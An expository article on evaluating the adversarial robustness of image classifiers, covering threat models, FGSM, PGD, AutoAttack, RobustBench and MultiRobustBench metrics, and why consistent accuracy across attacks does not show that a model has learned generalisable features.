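# What consistent robustness across attacks shows about a model's features

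## Attacks, threat models and the inference in question

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the correct answer when someone has altered its input to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture's pixel values and return a score for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "ship" or "frog". Researchers measure a classifier's robustness by running attacks, which are algorithms that search for harmful alterations, and counting the pictures it still classifies correctly.

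Papers usually report several attacks. If the results are similar, researchers may conclude that the robustness is genuine. Some also conclude that the model has learned features that generalise, meaning properties of images that still predict the correct label well in untested conditions. This second conclusion goes far beyond the measurements, and seeing how far requires knowing what an attack measures.

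### An adversarial example

The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The paper starts with a photograph that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and moves every pixel value up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The new picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. An adversarial example is a slightly altered input, like this one, that a model misclassifies even though the correct label has not changed.

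Goodfellow and colleagues explained why so small a change can have such a large effect by starting with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, $w^\top x$. A change $\eta$ to the input shifts that sum by $w^\top \eta$. If every entry of $\eta$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as the corresponding weight, every entry raises the sum, and the total shift is $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of input values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 150,000 input values and $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the sum rises by about 1,050 times the average weight size. Random noise of the same size raises the sum at some pixels and lowers it at others, so its effects largely cancel. Neural networks are not linear overall, but they argued that the networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

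### Threat models and robust accuracy

The threat model is the set $\Delta$ of changes that an attacker may make to an input. For pictures it usually contains every change up to a certain size,

$$\Delta_p = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\},$$

where $p$ fixes the way of measuring size and $\varepsilon$ is the budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a benchmark and public leaderboard for robust classifiers, use budgets small enough that the correct label should stay the same throughout the set.

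Take $n$ test pictures $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and write $f(x)$ for the class that the model predicts. True robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for all } \delta \in \Delta\big].$$

An attack $A$ searches the set and returns one change $\delta_i^A$ for each picture. Measured robust accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly after that one change:

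$$R_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta_i^A) = y_i\big].$$

It follows that $R \le R_A$. If the model is right about a picture under every change in $\Delta$, it is right under the one the attack returned, which belongs to $\Delta$, so every picture that counts towards $R$ also counts towards $R_A$. The difference between the two is the share of pictures for which an adversarial example exists but the attack found none. An attack can prove that a picture has an adversarial example, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

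Occasionally the bound is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. Their attack provably finds the most damaging allowed change for linear models. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$ (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1), it raised the error to 99%, so the true robust accuracy was 1%. The bound can also be far above the true value. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.7$ after testing a single weak attack. An attacker who may move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The model has to give that grey picture one label, so with ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy could not exceed 10%.

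The true robust accuracy of a neural network usually can't be computed. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method does it efficiently as networks grow. Certification methods prove lower bounds, but these are often far below the true value. Papers therefore nearly always report an upper bound, and how tight it is depends on the attack and its settings. In one case, Croce and colleagues cut a model's measured accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40% by running the same attack from 30 random starts instead of one.

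### How attacks search

The attack on the panda was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which belongs to the single-step gradient family. It uses the loss $L$, a number that is large when the model's answer is wrong, and the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would raise it. FGSM takes one step of full size in that direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

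where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), stress that FGSM's inventors designed it to be fast rather than optimal. Its weakness is that the gradient at the original picture may be a poor guide to the loss some distance away.

Iterative gradient attacks deal with this by taking many small steps and computing a new gradient at each. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD):

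$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and if a step leaves the threat model, the projection $\Pi$ moves the picture back to the nearest point inside it. PGD commonly starts from a random point in the set, and a researcher can rerun it from several. "PGD-20" means PGD with 20 steps. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) is another optimisation method that uses a different loss, which Mądry and colleagues minimise with PGD.

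The other families don't use the target model's gradients. Score-based attacks use only the model's score for each class. They test changes to the input and use the resulting scores to choose the next change or to estimate the gradient. Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label. RayS is among the strongest of these, but according to Croce and colleagues it still tends to overestimate robust accuracy. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples against a substitute model and then tries them on the target, because different networks often make the same mistakes. The attacker may train the substitute on labels obtained by querying the target, as *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) describes.

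### What attacks may change

All these algorithms search within a threat model. The most common is the L-infinity model, which limits the largest change to any pixel value. The usual limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The L2 model limits the straight-line length of the whole change, usually to 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The L1 model limits the sum of the absolute changes, so an attacker can make large changes to a few pixels. Spatial threat models permit small geometric changes such as shifts and rotations, and colour threat models permit colour changes across the picture. Perceptual threat models measure distance in a neural network's internal representation, as a proxy for how different two pictures look to a person.

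These sets overlap, but none of the usual ones contains the rest. Changing all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the usual L-infinity limit, produces a change with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Conversely, that L2 budget allows a single value to change by 0.5, about sixteen times the L-infinity limit. A classifier has a separate true robust accuracy for each set, and the definitions do not imply that these accuracies are close.

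Papers use "attack type" for both the search algorithm and the kind of change made to the input. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) lists eight attack types, all of them algorithms. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) lists four, of which three are gradient algorithms (FGSM, PGD and a variant with momentum) and the fourth makes a different kind of change, meant to preserve the picture's meaning. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) keeps the two senses apart, separating "norm threats" from different attacks within the same threat. Similar figures from FGSM, PGD and a score-based attack, all at 8/255, show consistency within a threat model, because the algorithms were about equally successful at searching the same set of allowed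 changes. Consistency across threat models has to be measured separately, for example by comparing figures for pixel changes with figures for rotations.

### Adversarial training

The main way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training, that is, training it on inputs that an attack has altered to raise its loss. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

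The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. The trainer takes a batch of pictures, runs an attack on each against the current model, adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures, and repeats with the next batch. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM, mixing altered and clean inputs, and their network's error rate on FGSM examples of handwritten digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD instead, because networks they had trained on large FGSM perturbations showed no robustness to PGD.

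Their CIFAR-10 model, trained with seven-step PGD at a budget of 8/255, shows that one classifier can have many different accuracy figures under the same threat model.

| Attack | Source of the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The model itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The model itself | 50.0% |
| CW, 30 steps | The model itself | 46.8% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The model itself | 45.8% |
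| CW, 30 steps | A separately trained copy | 78.7% |
| FGSM | A separately trained copy | 67.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained on clean pictures | 86.0% |
| FGSM | A copy trained on clean pictures | 85.6% |

Each accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, which is therefore at most 45.8%. Someone who ran only the last two attacks would have seen them agree almost perfectly, at about 86%.

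Adversarial training remains the standard approach. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, but they acknowledge that adversarial training and purification, which cleans the input before classifying it, still dominate the strongest widely adopted results.

### The argument from consistency

Authors rarely spell out the reasoning that leads from steady figures to general features. Set out in full, it needs four premises.

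1. Measured robust accuracy is steady across varied attacks.
2. Steady measurements are close to true robust accuracy.
3. Robustness under the tested threat models carries over to untested ones.
4. Only a model with stable, generally informative features would be this robust.

Conclusion: the model has learned generalisable features.

Different papers rely on different parts of this inference. *TwinViT-DeepJSCC* (2026), on a system for sending images over noisy radio channels, reports the highest accuracy among the compared methods under FGSM, PGD, a score-based attack and CW. It concludes that the improvement is "not tied to a single attack algorithm or access assumption". This is fair for those four attacks, and it amounts to premise 1 and weakly suggests premise 2.

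Premise 2 is explicit in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Ilyas and colleagues. To verify that a classifier was robust, they varied the attack and the step size, found that accuracy never dropped by more than 2%, and reported a plateau at 48.27%. The best general support for this kind of inference comes from Mądry and colleagues, who ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though isolated worse points might exist. The conjecture does not cover attacks that use other methods. Habibi and colleagues measured 76.10% accuracy under PGD with 100 steps and 76.63% under a version of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, adapted to models with random components. Although these figures differ by only 0.53 percentage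 points, a transfer attack reduced the same model's accuracy to 70.59%, so they do not treat the AutoAttack figure as a worst case.

*Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) illustrates premise 3. It reports that a model trained on L-infinity changes also beat the compared methods on L2 changes, and credits the model with "superior generalization ability". The L2 result measures robustness under a second threat model. It doesn't show how the model handles rotations or colour changes, still less how it handles new data. The word "generalization" can obscure this gap. *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense* (2025) applies it to a defence that held up against new attacks, although a new attack may search the same set of allowed changes as the old ones.

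Only premise 4 mentions features, which are, loosely, the functions of the input on which a model bases its answer. Two claims from the literature make the premise plausible. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that classifiers vulnerable to adversarial examples had not learned the true concepts behind the labels and had built a "Potemkin village" that works only on ordinary data. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that robust classifiers learn fundamentally different representations from standard ones, and that these tend to align better with salient characteristics of the data and with human perception. Neither claim justifies the word "only" in premise 4. Even if failure under attack shows that a model lacks the right concepts, it does not follow that success shows it has them, and a tendency among robust models allows exceptions.

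A related claim is that a large drop in accuracy from one attack to another shows that the model has a brittle decision boundary. The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the predicted class changes, and it is brittle if it passes so close to ordinary inputs that a small change crosses it. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) gives a typical example, a network trained on FGSM examples that scored 52% under FGSM and 9.78% under PGD with 100 steps. The low PGD score is enough to show that most pictures have errors within the perturbation budget. The drop also shows that FGSM missed an error on at least 42% of the pictures. The reason could be the shape of the boundary, the crudeness of a single step, or gradient masking, where the model's gradients do not lead to adversarial examples that exist.

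## How consistency across attacks is measured

Some drop in accuracy from FGSM to PGD is normal. Both attacks search the same set of changes, but PGD searches it more thoroughly, so it should find at least as many errors. Sound results within one threat model therefore show lower accuracy under stronger attacks. Attacks that search different sets, such as pixel changes and rotations, have no such order, so anyone who calls a model consistent across them has to decide first how difficult each set is.

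### The order to expect within one threat model

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on defences that merely obstruct gradient attacks, lists several patterns that attack results should follow. Iterative attacks should beat single-step ones. White-box attacks, which use full knowledge of the model, should beat black-box attacks, which can only query it or use a substitute. Allowing larger changes to the input should raise the success rate, and allowing unlimited changes should bring accuracy down to 0%. Randomly sampling 100,000 or more permitted changes should not find errors that gradient attacks miss.

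Most of these relations hold because one attacker's options include all of the other's. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can ignore them and run the black-box attack. A change of 4/255 is still allowed when the limit is 8/255. But this reasoning applies to the best possible attack of each kind, and a particular run of an algorithm can fall short of that. PGD would always at least match FGSM if it also tried the FGSM picture and kept whichever result fooled the model. The usual version does not do this, so FGSM can succeed on a few pictures where PGD fails, even if PGD succeeds on more pictures in total.

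In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) state that robustness in a white-box evaluation implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the reverse. This inference holds if the white-box attacker has tried everything. It is less safe if the attacker ran PGD with default settings, settings that Carlini and colleagues themselves consider insufficient.

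Equal accuracy under different attacks is possible but needs an explanation. For a linear model, FGSM already finds the most damaging permitted change, so PGD can only match it. If FGSM and PGD give the same accuracy on a deep network, the loss may be close to linear within the budget, or PGD may have got stuck. As expected, accuracy in the CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues falls from FGSM to PGD, falls again as PGD takes more steps, and is higher under every transfer attack.

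### Equal averages can hide disagreement

Suppose three attacks each break four pictures out of ten. Measured robust accuracy is the same 60% for each attack, but the number of pictures the model classifies correctly under all three depends on whether the attacks broke the same ones.

| Attack A breaks | Attack B breaks | Attack C breaks | Accuracy under each attack | Pictures that survive all three |
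|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 60% | 60% |
| 1–4 | 3–6 | 5–8 | 60% | 20% |
| 1–4 | 4–7 | 7–10 | 60% | 0% |

The last column is the worst-case accuracy over the suite, which counts a picture only if the model classifies it correctly after every attack. This is the figure that matters for security, because an attacker who can run all three attacks needs only one to work.

General limits follow from the same counting. Let $R_1, \dots, R_k$ be the measured robust accuracies of $k$ attacks on the same pictures, and $W$ the worst-case accuracy over the suite. A picture that survives every attack also survives the strongest one, so $W$ cannot exceed the lowest $R_j$. In the other direction, attack $j$ breaks a share $1 - R_j$ of the pictures, and together the attacks break the most when no two of them break the same picture. Hence

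$$\max\Big(0,\ 1-\sum_{j=1}^{k}(1-R_j)\Big)\ \le\ W\ \le\ \min_j R_j.$$

With three attacks at 60%, the limits are 0% and 60%, and the table shows that both can occur. The lower limit rises a little if the model also gets some unaltered pictures wrong, because those normally count as failures under every attack. The attacks can then differ only on the pictures the model gets right when unaltered. If its accuracy on unaltered pictures is $C$, $W$ is at least $C-\sum_j (C-R_j)$. For two attacks at 60%, a $C$ of 90% raises the lower limit from 20% to 30%.

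For two attacks, $R_1 + R_2 - 2W$ is the share of pictures that exactly one of them breaks. If the suite contained only attacks A and B from the middle row of the table, $W$ would be 40% and this share would also be 40% (pictures 1, 2, 5 and 6). Readers cannot calculate the share if a paper reports only $R_1$ and $R_2$.

True robust accuracy is never above $W$, because every attack in the suite stays within the threat model. Adding an attack can lower $W$ or leave it unchanged but can't raise it, so $W$ is always at least as tight an upper bound as the best single attack gives. Adding a weak attack raises an average over attacks, and that average can be higher than the lowest accuracy in the table. Croce and colleagues repeat Carlini's criticism that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, reported average performance over attacks when it should have reported the worst case.

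Some current papers report how often a model withstands every attack on the same picture. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) gives an "ensemble" accuracy, which counts a picture as correct only if the model classifies it correctly both in its original form and after each of FGSM, PGD with 20 steps, PGD with 100 steps and CW. But all four attacks follow the model's own gradients, so one flaw in those gradients could make them all less effective. The paper also reports results under AutoAttack, a more varied set of attacks.

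### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks into a suite that needs no tuning. Croce and Hein thought many defences looked strong because their developers had chosen poor attack settings or relied on PGD alone.

One component, APGD-CE, is PGD with an automatic step size and cross-entropy, the usual training loss. It starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$ and checks its progress at fixed points, the first after 22 of its 100 iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since then, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

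Cross-entropy has a weakness, however. When the model is almost certain of the correct class, the gradient becomes tiny, and computer arithmetic may round it to exactly zero. Multiplying all of a model's class scores by a large constant can produce this effect without changing a single prediction. APGD-T therefore runs the same search on a version of the difference of logits ratio loss,

$$\text{DLR loss} = -\,\frac{s_{\text{correct}}-s_{\text{rival}}}{s_{\text{first}}-s_{\text{third}}},$$

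where $s_{\text{correct}}$ is the correct class's score, $s_{\text{rival}}$ is the best score among the wrong classes, and $s_{\text{first}}$ and $s_{\text{third}}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. A constant that multiplies every score cancels out of the fraction. The "T" stands for "targeted": the attack aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them. Targeting matters in practice. On a CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues, the untargeted version left 46.03% of pictures correctly classified even with five random restarts, and the targeted version left 44.28%.

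FAB-T is also targeted, but it searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, and it succeeds if that change fits within the budget. The fourth component, Square Attack, is score-based and searches by trial and error, with up to 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack counts a picture as broken if any of its four attacks finds an adversarial example, so its result is a worst-case accuracy. Croce and Hein also report each attack's result separately. The table shows their figures, for perturbations of up to 8/255, on the model by Mądry and colleagues, which has 87.14% accuracy on unaltered pictures. The last column is the attack's figure minus AutoAttack's.

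| Attack | Measured robust accuracy | Pictures it missed that another component broke |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 44.75% | 0.71% |
| APGD-T | 44.28% | 0.24% |
| FAB-T | 44.75% | 0.71% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 9.06% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 44.04% | – |

The individual accuracies are almost nine points apart, but nearly all the pictures broken by the other attacks were also broken by APGD-T. The exceptions make up 0.24% of the test set, or 24 pictures if it has the standard 10,000. Accuracy is higher under Square Attack because that attack is weaker on this model, which doesn't count against the model. The plain average of the four accuracies, 46.72%, isn't a useful measure of robustness.

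Croce and colleagues give a reason for caution about such close agreement. Researchers have tried new attacks on the public models of Mądry and colleagues so often that some attacks may now be overfitted to them.

Results for other models in the same tests show why the input-by-input count is useful. A CIFAR-10 model from a method called sensible adversarial learning had 35.93% accuracy under APGD-T and 35.41% under FAB-T. Its worst-case accuracy was 34.22%, so for each of these attacks, at least 1.19% of the pictures survived it but fell to another. A model by Mądry and colleagues for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, scored 90.57% under both APGD attacks, which use gradients. Square Attack, a black-box attack, lowered that to 88.56%, so the matching APGD figures were two points too high, and the attack expected to be weaker was stronger.

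Across 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the model's original paper reported for all but one, where it came within 0.03 points. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models. None of its four attacks could have done this alone. Croce and Hein report how far each attack fell behind the best of the four on the model where it did worst by comparison: under 12 points for APGD-T, 59 for FAB-T, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD-CE. They recommend the suite as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest attack possible.

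At the opposite extreme, the failures can be completely nested. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that, on its models, FAB-T and Square Attack found no failures that the two APGD attacks had missed. $W$ then equals the accuracy under the two APGD attacks together. The paper calls this "consistent with the absence of gradient masking". The result doesn't support a much stronger claim, because an attack can also find nothing new when it is weak.

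Other researchers save time by dropping one of AutoAttack's attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, on the grounds that it was much less effective on the models tested, and uses a quarter of the test images. Its accuracies are about 0.5% higher than those on the public leaderboard. Removing an attack can't lower the measured accuracy on the same images, so differences this small between results from different versions of AutoAttack need careful interpretation.

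### RobustBench

The maintainers of the RobustBench leaderboard run AutoAttack themselves on each submitted model. They run its four components in sequence, each attacking only the images the model still classifies correctly. This gives the same worst-case accuracy as running all four components on every image, and it takes less time. But it doesn't measure the model's accuracy under each later attack alone, so the final figure doesn't show how often the components succeed on the same images.

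Croce and colleagues expect Square Attack, a black-box attack, to add little once the white-box attacks have finished. If it lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points at that stage, their software warns that the evaluation may be unreliable. They also restrict which models may enter the leaderboard. A model must have gradients that are generally not zero, must always give the same output for the same input, and must not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. These rules keep out designs that make standard attacks fail without making the model more robust. The leaderboard has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the lowest accuracy that any known evaluation has reached.

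In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for perturbations of up to 8/255 listed 98 robust models, none from later than 2024. The top model, a large 2024 network trained partly on 300 million synthetic images, classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack. No other evaluation of this model had found a lower accuracy under attack. An ordinary network on the same list scored 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack. Four entries that their developers had presented as defences scored below 2% under attack.

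The two columns can rank models differently. The second-place model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, more than the leader, but an attack adapted to its design cut this to 73.10%. RobustBench shows the same reversal on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, where the leader scored 42.66% and the runner-up scored 44.78% under AutoAttack but at most 42.25% once other attacks were counted. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, ranks by the AutoAttack column and so lists the 75.28% model as the most robust on CIFAR-10.

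Each leaderboard covers one threat model, generally the one the developers used in training, so a high position is evidence of robustness to only one set of changes.

### Why accuracies under different threat models are not comparable

RobustBench also has a CIFAR-10 leaderboard for L2 changes of up to 0.5. Bunzel gives the mean robust accuracy there as 76.36%, against 53.44% for L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. The two lists contain different models, and Bunzel points out that an L2 budget of 0.5 is also the weaker threat. A single model that scored 76% on L2 and 53% on L-infinity might therefore be doing equally well on both, relative to the difficulty of each.

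True robust accuracy can only fall as the budget grows, from the clean accuracy at a budget of zero to 0% at an unlimited one. So whatever a model scores under L-infinity changes, some L2 budget will give nearly the same figure. A researcher who was free to choose the budgets could make almost any model look consistent or inconsistent across threat models. Similar robust accuracy across attacks therefore means little without a rule for matching the budgets.

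Taking the worst case over all the sets, as AutoAttack does within one set, only partly measures consistency. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for several kinds of change at once, describes a test that includes one kind so severe that even the best model can only guess. Every model's combined accuracy is then no better than guessing, however well it does on the other kinds. An average of raw accuracies has a milder form of the same bias, because it also depends on how difficult the chosen tests are.

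Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence's claim, so the meaning of a bad result depends on what was claimed. If developers claim robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example outside that limit is useful to know about, but it refutes only the broader inference that the model is robust in general, not the developers' claim.

### MultiRobustBench

Dai and colleagues calibrate difficulty by asking how well a model could do if its developers had prepared for that particular test. They use "attack" for one kind of change at one strength, which in the terms used here is a threat model. For a model $h$ and a threat model $P$, let $\mathrm{acc}(h,P)$ be the model's robust accuracy and $\mathrm{acc}^*(P)$ the best that any model of the type under study could achieve. The competitiveness ratio compares the two. Over a set $K$ of threat models it has an average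 and a worst-case version:

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}} = 100\times \mathbb{E}_{P\in K}\left[\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}\right],\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}} = 100\times\min_{P\in K}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}.$$

The best achievable accuracy is unknown, so Dai and colleagues use the accuracy of specially trained networks instead. For each $P$, they train ResNet-18 networks, a fairly small standard design, on exactly that kind and strength of change and average the accuracy of three runs. A larger network can be more accurate than these networks, in which case the ratio exceeds 100.

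Some invented figures show what the calibration does.

| | L-infinity | L2 | Spatial | Average ratio | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist's accuracy | 50% | 75% | 60% | – | – |
| Model A's accuracy | 45% | 45% | 45% | – | – |
| Model A's ratio | 90 | 60 | 75 | 75 | 60 |
| Model B's accuracy | 40% | 60% | 48% | – | – |
| Model B's ratio | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Model B is more consistently robust than Model A. Its raw accuracies vary by 20 points, but it does equally well on every attack relative to the specialists. Model A would look more consistent if judged only by its raw accuracies, which are steady, but it falls far short of what is achievable on L2 changes.

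The second metric, the stability constant, measures whether accuracy drops sharply between threat models of similar difficulty. The difficulty $s(P)$ is the specialist's error rate. Take every pair in which the developers trained on $P_1$, the benchmark tests $P_2$, and the two difficulties differ by no more than $\alpha$ without being equal. The constant is the largest change in accuracy per unit of difficulty:

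$$L_\alpha(h)=\max_{P_1,\,P_2}\ \frac{|\mathrm{acc}(h,P_1)-\mathrm{acc}(h,P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|}.$$

Dai and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 3%. Suppose a model has 48% accuracy on the changes it trained on, where the specialist's error is 50%. On a new kind of change with a specialist error of 51%, the model has 46% accuracy, which gives a ratio of (48 − 46)/(51 − 50) = 2. On another, with a specialist error of 52%, it has 18% accuracy, which gives (48 − 18)/(52 − 50) = 15. A third kind has a specialist error of 60% and is excluded because that is more than 3 points from 50%. The stability constant is the larger ratio, 15, and lower values are better.

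The stability constant is hard to use in practice. The model with the best average competitiveness ratio has a stability constant of 1,901.25. Accuracy can't change by more than 100 percentage points, so if accuracy and difficulty are in the same units, the difference in difficulty used to calculate that constant was at most about 0.05 points. That is around five of 10,000 test pictures, and retraining the specialists could easily change it.

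A low constant can also mislead. One model has a constant of 1.75, but its developers trained it without any attack, so its clean accuracy is the only baseline for comparison. Dai and colleagues found that reducing $\alpha$ to 1% brought its constant to zero, because so few threat models were close enough in difficulty to count.

Dai and colleagues' benchmark tests 16 defended CIFAR-10 models on nine kinds of change: L1, L2 and L-infinity changes, colour shifts, small displacements of pixels, elastic distortions, two kinds of change to compressed JPEG data, and perceptual changes. Each kind is tested at 20 strengths, which gives 180 threat models and 2,880 evaluations. To save time, they used only APGD-T and FAB-T for the L1, L2 and L-infinity tests.

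The highest average ratio was 67.76, for a model trained on L1, L2 and L-infinity changes together. The highest worst-case ratio was 3.30. The specialist's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the model with that ratio had an accuracy of 3.3% or less on at least one of the 180 tests. Random guessing among ten classes gets 10%, so all 16 defences did worse than guessing in their worst cases.

The range of attack strengths matters when interpreting that finding. The L-infinity tests go up to 0.1, about three times the usual limit, and the L2 tests go up to 2.5, five times the usual limit. A ratio of 3.30 could come from a model that scored 2% where its specialist scored 60%, or from a much less serious failure in which the model scored 0.5% and the specialist only 15%.

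The averages for individual kinds of change still suggest real gaps in robustness. No model averaged more than 38.48 on elastic distortions or 50.35 on pixel displacements, so all of them were weak against spatial changes.

Average and worst-case results also varied independently. The three models with the best worst-case ratios ranked fourth, fifth and sixth by average ratio, and they had the lowest clean accuracies of all 16. In separate experiments on models trained with perceptual changes, extra synthetic data raised the average ratio and left the worst-case ratio about the same. Longer training raised the average ratio but lowered the worst-case ratio, a decline that Dai and colleagues traced to the elastic distortions.

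## What a large drop between attacks reveals

When a network scores 73% under one attack and 0% under another within the same threat model, the first attack missed errors that were already there and overstated the network's robustness by 73 points. The drop does not show why the first attack missed them. One possible reason is gradient masking, which is especially worrying because the same misleading gradients may also cause the next attack to fail.

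### How a gradient can mislead

Two pixel values are enough to show how masking works. Let $u$ and $v$ be the changes to them, each between −1 and 1, and suppose that an invented model has the margin

$$m(u,v) = 1 - 0.5u - 0.2v + v^3.$$

The margin is the correct class's score minus the best wrong class's score, so the model errs wherever it is negative. At the unaltered picture, raising either value lowers the margin, so FGSM raises both by the full amount. But the $v^3$ term, which is negligible near the picture, dominates further out, and the margin rises from 1 to 1.3. The model errs at a different corner of the permitted square, $u=1$ and $v=-1$, where the margin is −0.3.

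PGD also fails if it starts at the unaltered picture. It raises $u$ to 1 and then settles near $v=0.26$, where the margin is 0.47 and no small permitted change lowers the margin. From a random starting point, PGD succeeds whenever $v$ begins below −0.26, which happens 37% of the time, so ten random starts find the error about 99% of the time. Guessing points at random, without a gradient, works on fewer than one try in 100.

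Without the $v^3$ term, FGSM would find the lowest margin in the square, 0.3, and the model would be robust. The gradient at the picture is the same with or without the term, and FGSM fails in both cases, but only the model with the term has an error within the budget.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) plots the loss of real networks along the gradient's direction and finds a similar contrast. The loss rises quickly and stays high in an undefended network, and rises much less in a robust one. In a masked network, it rises sharply close to the picture and then falls again, so a single large step passes over the peak.

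### Checks for masking

A network can learn to mask its gradients during training, or a defence's design can mask them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call the second case obfuscated gradients and describe three forms. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds the pixel values. Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence includes random steps. Vanishing or exploding gradients, which often come from very long chains of computation, are too small or too large to use.

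The order that attack results should follow within one threat model doubles as a set of checks. Each of these results suggests that an attack is searching badly:

| Warning sign | Reason for suspicion |
|---|---|
| A single-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack has probably become stuck at a local optimum |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | The gradient that the white-box attack relies on is probably misleading |
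| Some pictures survive unlimited changes | The attack is missing errors that must exist when any change is allowed |
| Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss | Following a useful gradient should work at least as well as guessing |
| A much larger budget breaks few additional pictures | The attack is probably making poor use of the extra room |

Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, use a longer list, which adds that more iterations should make an attack succeed on more images and that a white-box attack should succeed more often than a transfer attack from a similar substitute model. They studied differentially private training, which limits how much a single training example can influence a model. With some settings, PGD's success rate against one network design stopped rising after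 about ten steps and never reached 100%, even at a budget of 0.3 on handwritten digits. Tursynbek and colleagues had earlier taken such results as a sign of improved robustness, but Boenisch and colleagues attribute them to unintended gradient masking. They saw no such plateau with a second network design.

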